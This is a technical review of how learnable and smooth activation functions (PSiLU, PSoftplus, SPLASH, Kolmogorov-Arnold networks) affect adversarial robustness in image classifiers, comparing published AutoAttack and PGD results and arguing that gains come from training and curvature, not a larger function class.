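In their workshop paper, Dai and colleagues applied this kind of argument to PReLU+ but not to PSiLU or PSoftplus. They suggested that the latter two do well because they are smooth and flexible enough to approximate ReLU. But a SiLU network can approximate ReLU just as closely if its weights make the inputs to SiLU large enough.

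The gains are the opposite of what we would expect if they came from a larger function class. PReLU and PELU let each unit compute new functions but did not improve on ReLU. PSiLU and PSoftplus both beat ReLU when training used generated images, even though their learnable parameter adds nothing to the function class.

### Equal function classes with different scores

Comparing each learnable function with its own fixed version shows the size of the training effect most clearly. The table uses AutoAttack scores from Dai and colleagues for models trained with six million generated images.

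| Fixed function | Learnable version | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | PSoftplus | 49.41% → 56.78% | 49.14% → 60.94% |
| SiLU | PSiLU | 54.07% → 55.20% | 55.10% → 60.37% |
| SiLU | PSSiLU | 54.07% → 58.21% | 55.10% → 61.96% |

On WRN-28-10, PSoftplus beats Softplus by 11.80 points, although the two networks can represent exactly the same functions. This is twice the gain from replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10 when both use ReLU.

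The last row is similar. The penalty on β drove it to zero during training, so the finished PSSiLU network was a PSiLU network, which can be rescaled into a plain SiLU network. A SiLU WRN-28-10 can therefore represent the classifier that scored 61.96%, but ordinary training with SiLU produced one that scored 55.10%.

Dai and colleagues gave two explanations for their gains, a larger function class and easier optimisation. As evidence for the larger class, they pointed out that networks with learnable functions reached higher robust accuracy on the training images than networks with fixed ones. An experiment with no learnable activation parameters shows why this evidence is weak. Singla, Singla and colleagues, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PSiLU (which they call PSwish) at five fixed values of α. These are the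 results at the end of training, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD:

| α | Activation curvature | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 73.6% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 83.6% |

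All five networks have the same number of parameters and the same function class, yet their robust accuracy on the training images ranges from 47% to 89%. Higher robust accuracy on the training images therefore isn't evidence of a larger function class.

Raising α increases capacity in the practical sense of fitting more training data, but a researcher can do this by choosing a larger fixed α. Most of the extra fit did not carry over to new images. Between α = 1 and α = 10, robust accuracy rose by 33 points on the training images and by less than two on the test images.

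### Why the starting scale matters

The usual starting point makes it difficult for training to find the right scale without help, even if training can absorb α into the weights.

Batch normalisation starts with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so most inputs to the activation function lie between −2 and 2. SiLU bends gradually from about −4 to 4, which covers nearly all of them. Near zero, it is approximately x/2 + x²/4. At an input of 0.1, the quadratic term is a twentieth of the linear term, so the function is almost linear. With α = 14, the bend narrows to between about −0.29 and 0.29. If the inputs are normally distributed, about 22% fall inside that range, and the function acts much like ReLU on the rest.

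WRN-28-10 applies its activation function to about 9,000 channels, each with its own scale. To get the effect of raising α from 1 to 10, a SiLU network has to multiply all these scales by ten. A PSiLU network can do it by changing one number, whose gradient combines contributions from every unit.

Weight decay can make the change harder still. This standard technique shrinks the weights slightly at each update, which is equivalent to penalising their squares. If it also applies to the scales in batch normalisation, a scale of 10 is penalised a hundred times as much as a scale of 1. Smaller scales shrink the inputs to a SiLU, pushing them towards its nearly linear middle. ReLU does not have this problem because ReLU(αx)/α = ReLU(x) for any positive α, so shrinking its inputs leaves its shape unchanged.

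This may be why Huang, Lu and colleagues found in 2023 that the benefit of smooth activation functions is sensitive to weight decay. Weight decay matters for ReLU networks too. Gowal and colleagues found that removing it lowered the robust accuracy of a ReLU WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 45.74%. Comparing activation functions at a single weight decay setting may therefore favour the function that suits that setting.

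The value of α seems to matter more than whether it is learned. In the workshop paper by Dai and colleagues, which tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone, PSiLU and PSoftplus did little or no better with a learned α than with the best fixed one, so learning α mainly saved a search over fixed values.

PSSiLU's gain over PSiLU when training with generated images is harder to explain, because the trained networks ended up with the same form of activation function. Having a nonzero β temporarily during training may have led to a better solution, but the evidence comes from only one run per network.

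### Smooth functions with no added parameters

Smooth activation functions can improve robustness even when they add no parameters. In 2020, Xie, Yuille and three co-authors proposed smooth adversarial training, which replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation. On ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, with no extra computation.

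One explanation for the gain is that smoother activation functions give smoother gradients, which should help PGD find harder adversarial examples during training and give better weight updates. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero, so a tiny change in an image can abruptly change the direction of the attack or of the weight update. SiLU's slope changes only from 0.495 to 0.505 as the input goes from −0.01 to 0.01.

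Singla and colleagues note that this work used a one-step training attack. A misleading gradient probably does more harm there than in a ten-step attack, which recomputes its direction after every step. The gain might therefore be smaller with stronger training attacks, and the results on CIFAR-10 fit that expectation. Gowal and colleagues compared six fixed activation functions in a WRN-28-10 trained with ten-step PGD:

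| Activation function | CIFAR-10 alone | With 500,000 extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU does best in both columns, but it beats ReLU by only 0.60 and 1.13 points. GELU beats ReLU only with the extra photographs. Smoothness alone does not predict the ranking. Softplus is as smooth as SiLU but does slightly worse than ReLU, while leaky ReLU, which has a kink, does slightly better than ReLU without the extra photographs.

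How much poor scaling hurts an activation function seems to depend on the training procedure. In these experiments, Softplus came within 0.6 points of ReLU. In Dai and colleagues' fixed-shape experiment, it trailed ReLU by about four points on ResNet-18, and by ten on WRN-28-10 with generated images. Some of the large gains from learning α may therefore reflect how badly their procedure suited the fixed version. The gains over ReLU, which is a fairer baseline, are smaller.

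Fixed smooth functions had a clearer advantage in Peng and colleagues' ImageNet test, where plain SiLU beat ReLU by 3.48 points and did slightly better than PSiLU. SiLU and PSiLU networks can represent the same functions, so the small difference between them must also come from training.

In a more recent comparison, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice. They trained networks with ReLU and ten other functions, using three kinds of adversarial training examples and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both. They preferred ReLU with a fixed learning rate but considered TELU, a smooth function, a strong alternative with a varying one.

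This is weak evidence against smooth functions because it measures robustness with the one-step fast gradient sign method. That test can miss a complete failure, as it did for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. It may also favour ReLU. If ReLU's kink weakens one-step attacks during training, it could also weaken them during testing, making a ReLU network look more robust than it is.

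### Curvature and robust overfitting

Singla and colleagues argued that curvature matters more than smoothness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five activation functions and compared the final network with the version that early stopping would have kept. LiSHT is x · tanh(x), and Mish is a smooth function similar to SiLU. The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, with the smooth functions in order of decreasing curvature and ReLU placed second because of its kink.

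| Activation function | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The functions with less curvature overfit less. LiSHT loses 3.10 points between early stopping and the end of training, ReLU loses 1.81 and SiLU loses 0.50. But SiLU overfits less largely because it fits the training images less well. With early stopping, ReLU scores 1.65 points higher than SiLU.

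Early stopping also removes SiLU's advantage on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. At the end of training, SiLU scored 24.29% and ReLU 18.81%, but with early stopping, SiLU scored 25.82% and ReLU 25.91%.

This result helps explain why, on WRN-28-10 without extra images, SiLU scored 1.53 points above ReLU in Dai and colleagues' preprint but 3.56 points below it in their workshop paper. A function that overfits little has less to gain from a better learning-rate schedule. Gowal and colleagues found that the schedule had a similar effect on ReLU, which scored 47.49% with a gradual cosine schedule and 50.80% with one that drops suddenly.

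Singla and colleagues also compared ReLU and SiLU in 28-layer WRNs of different widths. At the end of training, a SiLU network with a width multiplier of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a multiplier of 15, which has about 14 times as many weights. SiLU's advantage disappeared in the widest networks. Early stopping would probably have reduced it in the narrower ones too, since ReLU networks lose more accuracy than SiLU networks late in training.

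This effect does not require a smooth bend. Leaky ReLU has a slope of k on negative inputs, so the kink at zero has size 1 − k. At k = 0.5, robust accuracy at the end of training was 52.7% on the training images and 48.7% on the test images. At k = −0.2, where the kink is larger, the figures were 85.9% and 48.2%.

The leaky ReLU experiment may also explain why PReLU did poorly after learning a negative slope for negative inputs. Changing the slope k from 0 to −0.2 raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points on the training images but lowered it by 1.3 points on the test images. Training can therefore push the slope below zero even though this hurts generalisation.

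Singla and colleagues' theoretical argument links activation curvature to the distance an attacker must move an image. Suppose the network's output is c away from the decision boundary, its gradient has size g, and ν > 0 measures how sharply the output can bend towards the boundary. If a quadratic approximates the output well, the distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

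With c = g = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero and falls to 0.5 when ν = 4. In a network with one hidden layer, ν depends on the activation function's second derivative, so more curvature could bring adversarial examples closer. Singla and colleagues measured larger ν in trained networks whose activation functions had more curvature, but they offered the theory as intuition and did not prove that robustness must fall.

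The rescaling argument shows why such a proof can't rest on activation curvature alone. PSiLU with α = 10 has a curvature of 5, while SiLU has 0.5, but a SiLU network with suitably rescaled weights computes the same function as the PSiLU network, with the same ν and the same adversarial examples. Activation curvature is meaningful for robustness only relative to the scale of the activation's inputs, which depends on the starting weights, batch normalisation and weight decay.

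### The range from 4 to 10

The most detailed study of curvature is by Yu and colleagues, who tested three families of activation functions. The first is PSoftplus. Multiplying its derivative by x gives the second, PSiLU, and multiplying PSiLU's derivative by x gives the third. Their curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively. In all three, α can be absorbed into the weights, so changing it never enlarges the function class.

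They set α by hand to each whole number from 1 to 50 and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each combination of function and α. They trained with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation, and tested with AutoAttack. Plotting robust accuracy against α gave a different curve for each of the three functions, but plotting it against curvature gave nearly the same curve for all three, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. They found the same range with two other training methods, with WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100.

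The table compares several fixed functions with the three families at a curvature of 7.

| Activation function | Activation curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| PSoftplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
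| PSiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

The paper lists a curvature of 0.362 for Mish, but its formula gives about 0.64. With that correction, scores rise with curvature across SiLU, Mish and GELU. GELU is very close to PSiLU with α = 1.7, so much of its 3.61-point lead over SiLU may reflect a better scale. Curvature is a good guide only among functions that otherwise resemble ReLU. ELU has higher curvature than GELU but scores much lower, perhaps because its output approaches −1 for very negative inputs, while the others approach zero.

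PSiLU with α fixed at 14 beats ReLU by 3.42 points and SiLU by 6.71, without learning any activation parameter. This is the best evidence that a well-chosen fixed shape can produce gains as large as most of those Dai and colleagues obtained with a learnable shape.

Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so they cannot say exactly where the peak lies. They also picked the curvature for the table after seeing the trend. But the trend comes from 150 networks, and the three functions in the table score within 0.30 points of one another, so chance is unlikely to explain a lead of more than three points.

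### Sharpness of the loss

To explain the decline at high curvature, Yu and colleagues looked at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Large values on its diagonal mean the loss bends sharply as individual weights change. Earlier research had linked such sharp solutions to poorer generalisation.

Consider a network with one hidden layer and activation function φ, trained to bring its output f close to a target y. Its loss is (f − y)²/2. Let w be the weight that connects an input x to a hidden unit, z the total input to that unit, and v the weight from the unit to the output. Then

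$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \big(v\,\varphi'(z)\,x\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\varphi''(z)\,x^2$$

Suppose v = x = 1, z = 0 and the error f − y is 0.5. PSiLU has a slope of 0.5 at zero for every α, so the first term of the second derivative is always 0.25. The second term is 0.25 for α = 1 and 3.5 for α = 14, so raising α from 1 to 14 increases the second derivative from 0.5 to 3.75. This increase grows with the prediction error, and adversarial training tends to leave larger errors than ordinary training.

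Yu and colleagues then measured the typical size of the diagonal values in ResNet-18. It was lowest for curvatures between 4 and 10 and rose on either side, which matches the pattern in robustness.

The match is suggestive, but the formula gives a reason for the loss to become sharper only at high curvature, and the loss also becomes sharper when curvature falls below 4. Yu and colleagues argued that low-curvature functions are too close to linear, and clean accuracy did fall at low curvature. They took these measurements on networks with ordinary training, so the results do not show what happens under adversarial training.

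Sharpness also depends on how the network is parameterised. A SiLU network can reproduce a PSiLU network with α = 10 by using scales ten times as large. The two networks then classify every image identically, but the second derivatives with respect to those scales are a hundred times smaller in the SiLU network. Lower sharpness therefore need not mean that the learned function is better.

### Whether the range holds elsewhere

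The curvatures that Dai and colleagues' networks learned without extra images also fall inside this range, although the training method was different. This agreement does not show that training can find the shape that works best on new images. In Singla and colleagues' experiment, PSiLU with α = 10 fitted the altered training images better than SiLU or ReLU did. Since PSiLU approaches ReLU as α grows, the fit is probably best at some intermediate α, and training may have moved towards that value. Dai and colleagues' best fixed setting for PSiLU had a curvature of only about 2.5, well below the range.

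The pattern doesn't hold for larger photographs either. SiLU has a curvature of 0.5, yet it beat PSiLU, PSSiLU and ReLU in both Peng and colleagues' ImageNet test and Dai and colleagues' ImageNette test. The range of 4 to 10 comes entirely from experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Strong results on CIFAR-10 also don't require high curvature. The WRN-94-16 that reached 73.71% uses SiLU, and the vision transformer that reached 74.97% uses GELU. These networks trained for much longer and on far more images than the ResNet-18s in the curvature study, which may have given them time to adjust the scale of their inputs. They might do better with more curvature, but the results on small networks don't establish that.

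### The same function as a way to reduce capacity

The difficulty of calling α "capacity" is clearest in Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, which three of the same researchers wrote before the curvature study. It proposes the activation function

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{-\alpha x}) + x$$

after limiting x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. Without the limit, this is exactly PSoftplus, because adding x is the same as multiplying the expression inside the logarithm by e^(αx). Dai and colleagues expected a learnable α to increase capacity. *RCR-AF* argues that a larger α improves robustness by reducing it.

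The paper measures capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a class can fit random labels. It derives an upper bound on this complexity that falls as α rises with γ held fixed. This reduction depends on the limit, under which a larger α allows a narrower range of inputs and outputs. Without the limit, the function's steepest slope approaches 1 for every α, matching ReLU's, so the bound gives no advantage over ReLU.

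In the experiments, γ was about 66.7. With α = 10, the limit applies only to inputs beyond ±6.67, which are extremely rare if the inputs have a standard normal distribution. With α = 100, it applies beyond ±0.67 and affects about half of them. The function is therefore practically identical to PSoftplus at moderate values of α. The bound also includes a factor of 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) for the reduced slope, but with this γ it differs from 1 by only about 10⁻²⁹.

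*RCR-AF* reports that its activation function gives better robustness under AutoAttack than ReLU, GELU and SiLU. Reduced complexity is unlikely to be the reason at moderate α. Singla and colleagues found that raising α from 0.5 to 10 in the closely related PSiLU made networks fit their training images much more closely, whereas a reduction in practical capacity would make the fit worse. A suitable curvature explains the result better and requires no change in the function class.

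## What happens when activation functions carry many parameters

Sharing one or two learnable parameters across a whole network is barely a test of whether activation functions are a good place to add capacity. Other designs give activation functions far more parameters, from eight per layer to eight or more for every connection between units. Some of the larger designs did well against PGD after adversarial training, but most of the tests used weak attacks.

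### A separate activation function for each channel

Suppose each channel in ResNet-18 had its own α and β, the two parameters of PSSiLU. The network applies its activation function to 64 channels after the first layer and to 3,840 more in its eight blocks, counting each layer's channels separately. Two parameters for each of these 3,904 channels would total 7,808, about 0.07% of the network's parameters. One extra channel inside a block in the last stage would add 9,216 weights, more than all of these activation parameters combined.

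A WRN could absorb a separate α for each channel just as it absorbs a shared one, so only the β values would expand the set of functions it can represent. Dai and colleagues tested only shared parameters.

*Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) describes several richer families of learnable activation functions, including rational functions, which divide one polynomial by another, with learnable coefficients in both. Even eight activation parameters per channel would add only about 31,000 parameters to ResNet-18, or 0.3% of the network.

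### SPLASH

Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi (2020), in *SPLASH*, proposed an activation function that consists of eight straight segments. It bends at seven fixed inputs (−2.5, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2.5), and training sets the slopes:

$$h(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{4} a_s^{+}\max(0,\,x-b_s)+\sum_{s=1}^{4} a_s^{-}\max(0,\,-x-b_s)$$

Here the b values are 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, and the eight a values are learnable. The function starts as ReLU, with the first a⁺ equal to 1 and the other seven a values at 0. If training changed the second a⁺ to −0.5 and the first a⁻ to 0.2, an input of 2 would give 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and an input of −2 would give 0.4.

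All SPLASH units in a layer share eight parameters, so ResNet-20, a small residual network with 19 activation layers, gains only 152. Unlike the α in PSiLU, these parameters enlarge the function class, because one SPLASH unit can replace several ReLU units. In Shmalo's bound for two-layer networks, each SPLASH unit would count as seven ReLU units.

SPLASH seems to have helped ordinary training because its activation functions could change shape during training, rather than because it offered a larger function class. As with PSSiLU, this freedom seems to matter more than the final shape. When Tavakoli and colleagues trained a new ResNet-20 with the learned shapes fixed from the start, it did no better than one with ReLU. In the original run, the functions had first resembled leaky ReLU and later become roughly symmetric, with positive outputs on both sides of zero. A restricted version that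 could reach the final shapes but not the earlier ones did worse than full SPLASH.

Tavakoli and colleagues also attacked their networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows how many of these attacks succeeded against ResNet-20, averaged over five attempts.

| Attack | ReLU | SPLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one pixel | 689 | 493 |
| Boundary attack, which sees only the network's outputs | 790 | 621 |
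| One-step gradient attack, limit 0.04 | 736 | 617 |
| Carlini–Wagner, a multi-step gradient attack | 903 | 870 |

SPLASH did better in every row, but the networks were trained without adversarial examples, and the tests included neither PGD nor AutoAttack. Its advantage also shrank from 196 images under the one-pixel attack to 33 under Carlini–Wagner, the strongest of the four attacks. Networks like these can resist some one-step attacks and still fail against PGD, as Mądry and colleagues' networks did, so the SPLASH results do not show whether more flexible activation functions help adversarial training.

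### A learnable curve on every connection

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which researchers introduced in 2024, put far more parameters into activation functions. In an ordinary layer, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each unit adds up the results and applies a fixed activation function. In a KAN layer, each connection has its own learnable curve φ, and the unit only adds:

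$$y_j=\sum_i \varphi_{ij}(x_i)$$

The design is named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable. Arslan, Guo and Li (2025), in *Neuromanifold-Regularized KANs for Shape-fair Feature Representations*, point out that these one-variable functions may be very complicated. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a KAN of practical size can represent a given classifier.

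Each curve is usually a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. A cubic spline with five intervals is a weighted sum of eight fixed, overlapping bumps, and training adjusts the eight weights. A KAN layer built from these splines therefore has eight times as many parameters as an ordinary layer with the same number of inputs and outputs (*KANtize*, 2026). The original implementation adds a few more parameters per connection. By the formula in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about 2.9 million parameters, while an ordinary layer of that size has about 263,000.

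The increase in computation depends on the implementation. The formula for the original code gives about 262 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with 2 in an ordinary layer. In *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), a KAN needed 52.9 million operations, while an ordinary network with almost the same number of parameters needed 1.63 million. A program can avoid much of this computation by evaluating the eight bumps once for each input and reusing the results for all of that input's connections. The layer then needs closer to eight times as many operations as an ordinary layer of the same dimensions.

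Yu, Yu and Wang compared small KANs with ordinary fully connected networks at equal parameter counts and at equal computation. The ordinary networks were more accurate on image datasets in both comparisons, while KANs were better at fitting mathematical formulas when parameter counts were equal. Adding splines to the ordinary networks removed KANs' advantage on formulas but barely improved accuracy on images. Giving every connection its own spline, rather than only every input or output, also made little difference. These experiments measured accuracy without attacks, but they give no reason to expect learnable curves to be a generally better use of parameters for classifying images.

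### KANs without adversarial training

The first studies of KANs under attack disagreed, as Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) recount in *KAN-Robust-Bench*. Ostanin and colleagues found a KAN less robust than an ordinary network on MNIST. Djosic and colleagues found that the ordinary network did best on MNIST against a one-step attack, but two KAN variants did better than it against PGD. Ibrahum and colleagues, using traffic signs, found that whether KANs were more robust depended on the architecture.

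Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, showed how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained fully connected KANs and ordinary networks of similar total size on unaltered images. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 32/255, the largest pair gave these results:

| Attack | KAN, 35.7 million parameters | Ordinary network, 33.7 million |
|---|---|---|
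| One-step gradient attack | 37.83% | 9.57% |
| Square Attack | 24.20% | 2.38% |
| PGD | 1.64% | 4.78% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.05% |

AutoAttack reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero, although the first two attacks alone would have suggested that the KAN was much more robust. On MNIST, convolutional KANs kept up to 18.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary convolutional networks kept almost none. On CIFAR-10, every KAN and every ordinary network scored 0.00%.

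Attacks computed on a different network are another unreliable test of robustness. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between types of KAN because they overfit to the curves used by the type they were computed on. A KAN may therefore resist these examples and still be easy to fool with an attack that uses its own gradients.

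Arslan and colleagues report much higher scores on CIFAR-10, with 50.7% under AutoAttack for their KAN and 23.8% for ResNet-18. The test is doubtful, because their paper describes no adversarial training and an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 should score close to zero at the usual perturbation limit. Even if the scores are accurate, they would not favour extra activation parameters. Arslan and colleagues argue that unrestricted KANs are too flexible, and their method works by restricting the curves. A convolutional network that kept only its largest activations scored 50.5%, almost the same as their KAN.

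### KANs with adversarial training

Alter and colleagues also trained their networks adversarially with PGD on CIFAR-10 and KMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten characters. The table gives robust accuracy at limits of 32/255 for KMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each pair lists the KAN before the ordinary network.

| Dataset and size | Parameters (millions) | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
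| KMNIST, small | 0.51 / 0.51 | 62.1% / 49.1% | 55.8% / 53.0% |
| KMNIST, medium | 4.7 / 5.0 | 72.4% / 66.0% | 71.0% / 70.6% |
| KMNIST, large | 35.7 / 33.7 | 57.8% / 41.9% | 53.2% / 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 34.9 / 34.2 | 31.3% / 23.7% | 50.2% / 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 74.3 / 69.4 | 34.6% / 21.5% | 52.3% / 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 152.0 / 142.2 | 35.6% / 25.0% | 52.4% / 45.2% |

The small KMNIST networks come closest to a direct comparison between adding activation parameters and adding width. Both have one hidden layer, with 64 units in the KAN and 640 in the ordinary network. Each KAN connection has ten parameters, so the two networks have almost the same number of parameters. The KAN scored 13 points higher under PGD.

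That lead probably overstates the small KAN's advantage in robustness. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it fooled the small KAN more often than PGD did, which suggests that the KAN's gradients were a poor guide for PGD. If each network is scored by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, the KAN's lead falls from 13.0 to 6.6 points. In the medium and large pairs, the same adjustment leaves leads of 5.1 and 11.3 points. AutoAttack might reduce the leads further, but Alter and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results for the adversarially trained networks. The small and medium KANs were also about six points less accurate on clean inputs than their counterparts.

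On CIFAR-10, the parameter counts match less closely than the totals make it seem, because both kinds of network end in the same large, ordinary fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters. Subtracting those layers leaves about 840,000 parameters in the small KAN's convolutions and 93,000 in the small ordinary network's, a ninefold difference. The ratio is 3.8 for the medium pair and 2.3 for the large one. The KANs therefore had many more parameters, and did much more arithmetic, in the layers that process the image.

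Extra convolutional parameters alone do not explain the KANs' lead, however. In this experiment, splines helped more than adding ordinary channels and layers. The largest ordinary network had about 7.5 million convolutional parameters, nine times as many as the smallest KAN, but scored 6.3 points lower under PGD.

But the ordinary networks were a weak baseline. The largest scored 25.0% with 142 million parameters, while the 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained with early stopping scored 53.3% against ten-step PGD. The best KAN was almost 18 points below the ResNet-18. The splines may have compensated for a poor architecture or for only 20 passes through the training data, in which case they might add little to a well-trained residual network. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of spline parameters from that of the curves' smoothness, which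 helps some networks without adding parameters.

Better-designed KANs can be as robust to PGD as standard networks. Meymani and Razavi-Far adversarially trained three image classifiers that combine KAN ideas with other components. PoolKANNeXt, a convolutional design, did best on CIFAR-10, with 85.27% clean accuracy and 54.59% against 100-step PGD with three restarts. The other two scored 41.37% and 37.32%. This range suggests that the rest of the architecture and the training procedure matter a great deal, especially since the networks trained for 30, 50 and 200 epochs.

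Meymani and Razavi-Far did not include an ordinary network for comparison, so their results cannot show what the learnable curves contributed. They also did not use AutoAttack. Any accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, but they took their scores to be meaningful lower bounds because robust accuracy barely changed between 10 and 100 PGD steps.

### Splines in networks with limited sensitivity

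The theoretical case for learnable activation functions is stronger when the designer limits how much each layer can amplify its input. In *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020) wanted to add capacity through the activation functions while bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. They proved that the best functions for their training objective include piecewise-linear ones, and they penalised unnecessary bends.

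Limiting the weights makes the shape of each unit's activation function more important. For example, an ordinary network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one for x and one for −x. If neither layer may increase Euclidean distances and the weights within each layer are equal in size, each weight can be at most 1/√2 in size, so the network can compute at most |x|/2. A single unit with a learnable activation function can compute |x| itself within the same limit.

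*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this advantage. Under such limits, no activation function that acts on one number at a time lets a network approximate a larger class of functions than learnable splines with at least three straight segments. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) developed an efficient way to train these networks and found they compared favourably with other designs under the same limit.

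Here activation parameters do add useful capacity, because the weights cannot replace them. Standard adversarial training puts no such limit on the weights, so the theorem does not apply to ResNet-18 or WRN-28-10.

KANs can use a similar idea without a strict limit. In *Training and Verifying robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber used the spline formulas to estimate a KAN's sensitivity near each image and trained the KAN to reduce it. The resulting KAN came close to the robustness of an adversarially trained one but, according to Meymani and Razavi-Far, did not exceed it.

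### No comparison at equal size and compute

No published study appears to compare extra width, extra depth and extra activation parameters under adversarial training at both equal parameter count and equal compute. Alter and colleagues matched total parameters but not compute, and did not test depth separately from width. Yu, Yu and Wang matched parameters and compute separately, but did not use attacks. The activation studies with the most reliable tests, such as Yu, Su and Zhu's work on curvature, used AutoAttack but added almost no parameters.

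A fair comparison at equal parameter count would require a much narrower network. If every weight in WRN-28-10 became a spline with eight parameters, the width multiplier would have to shrink by a factor of √8, from 10 to about 3.5. Nobody has tested whether the splines could make up for the lost channels when the network is evaluated with AutoAttack.
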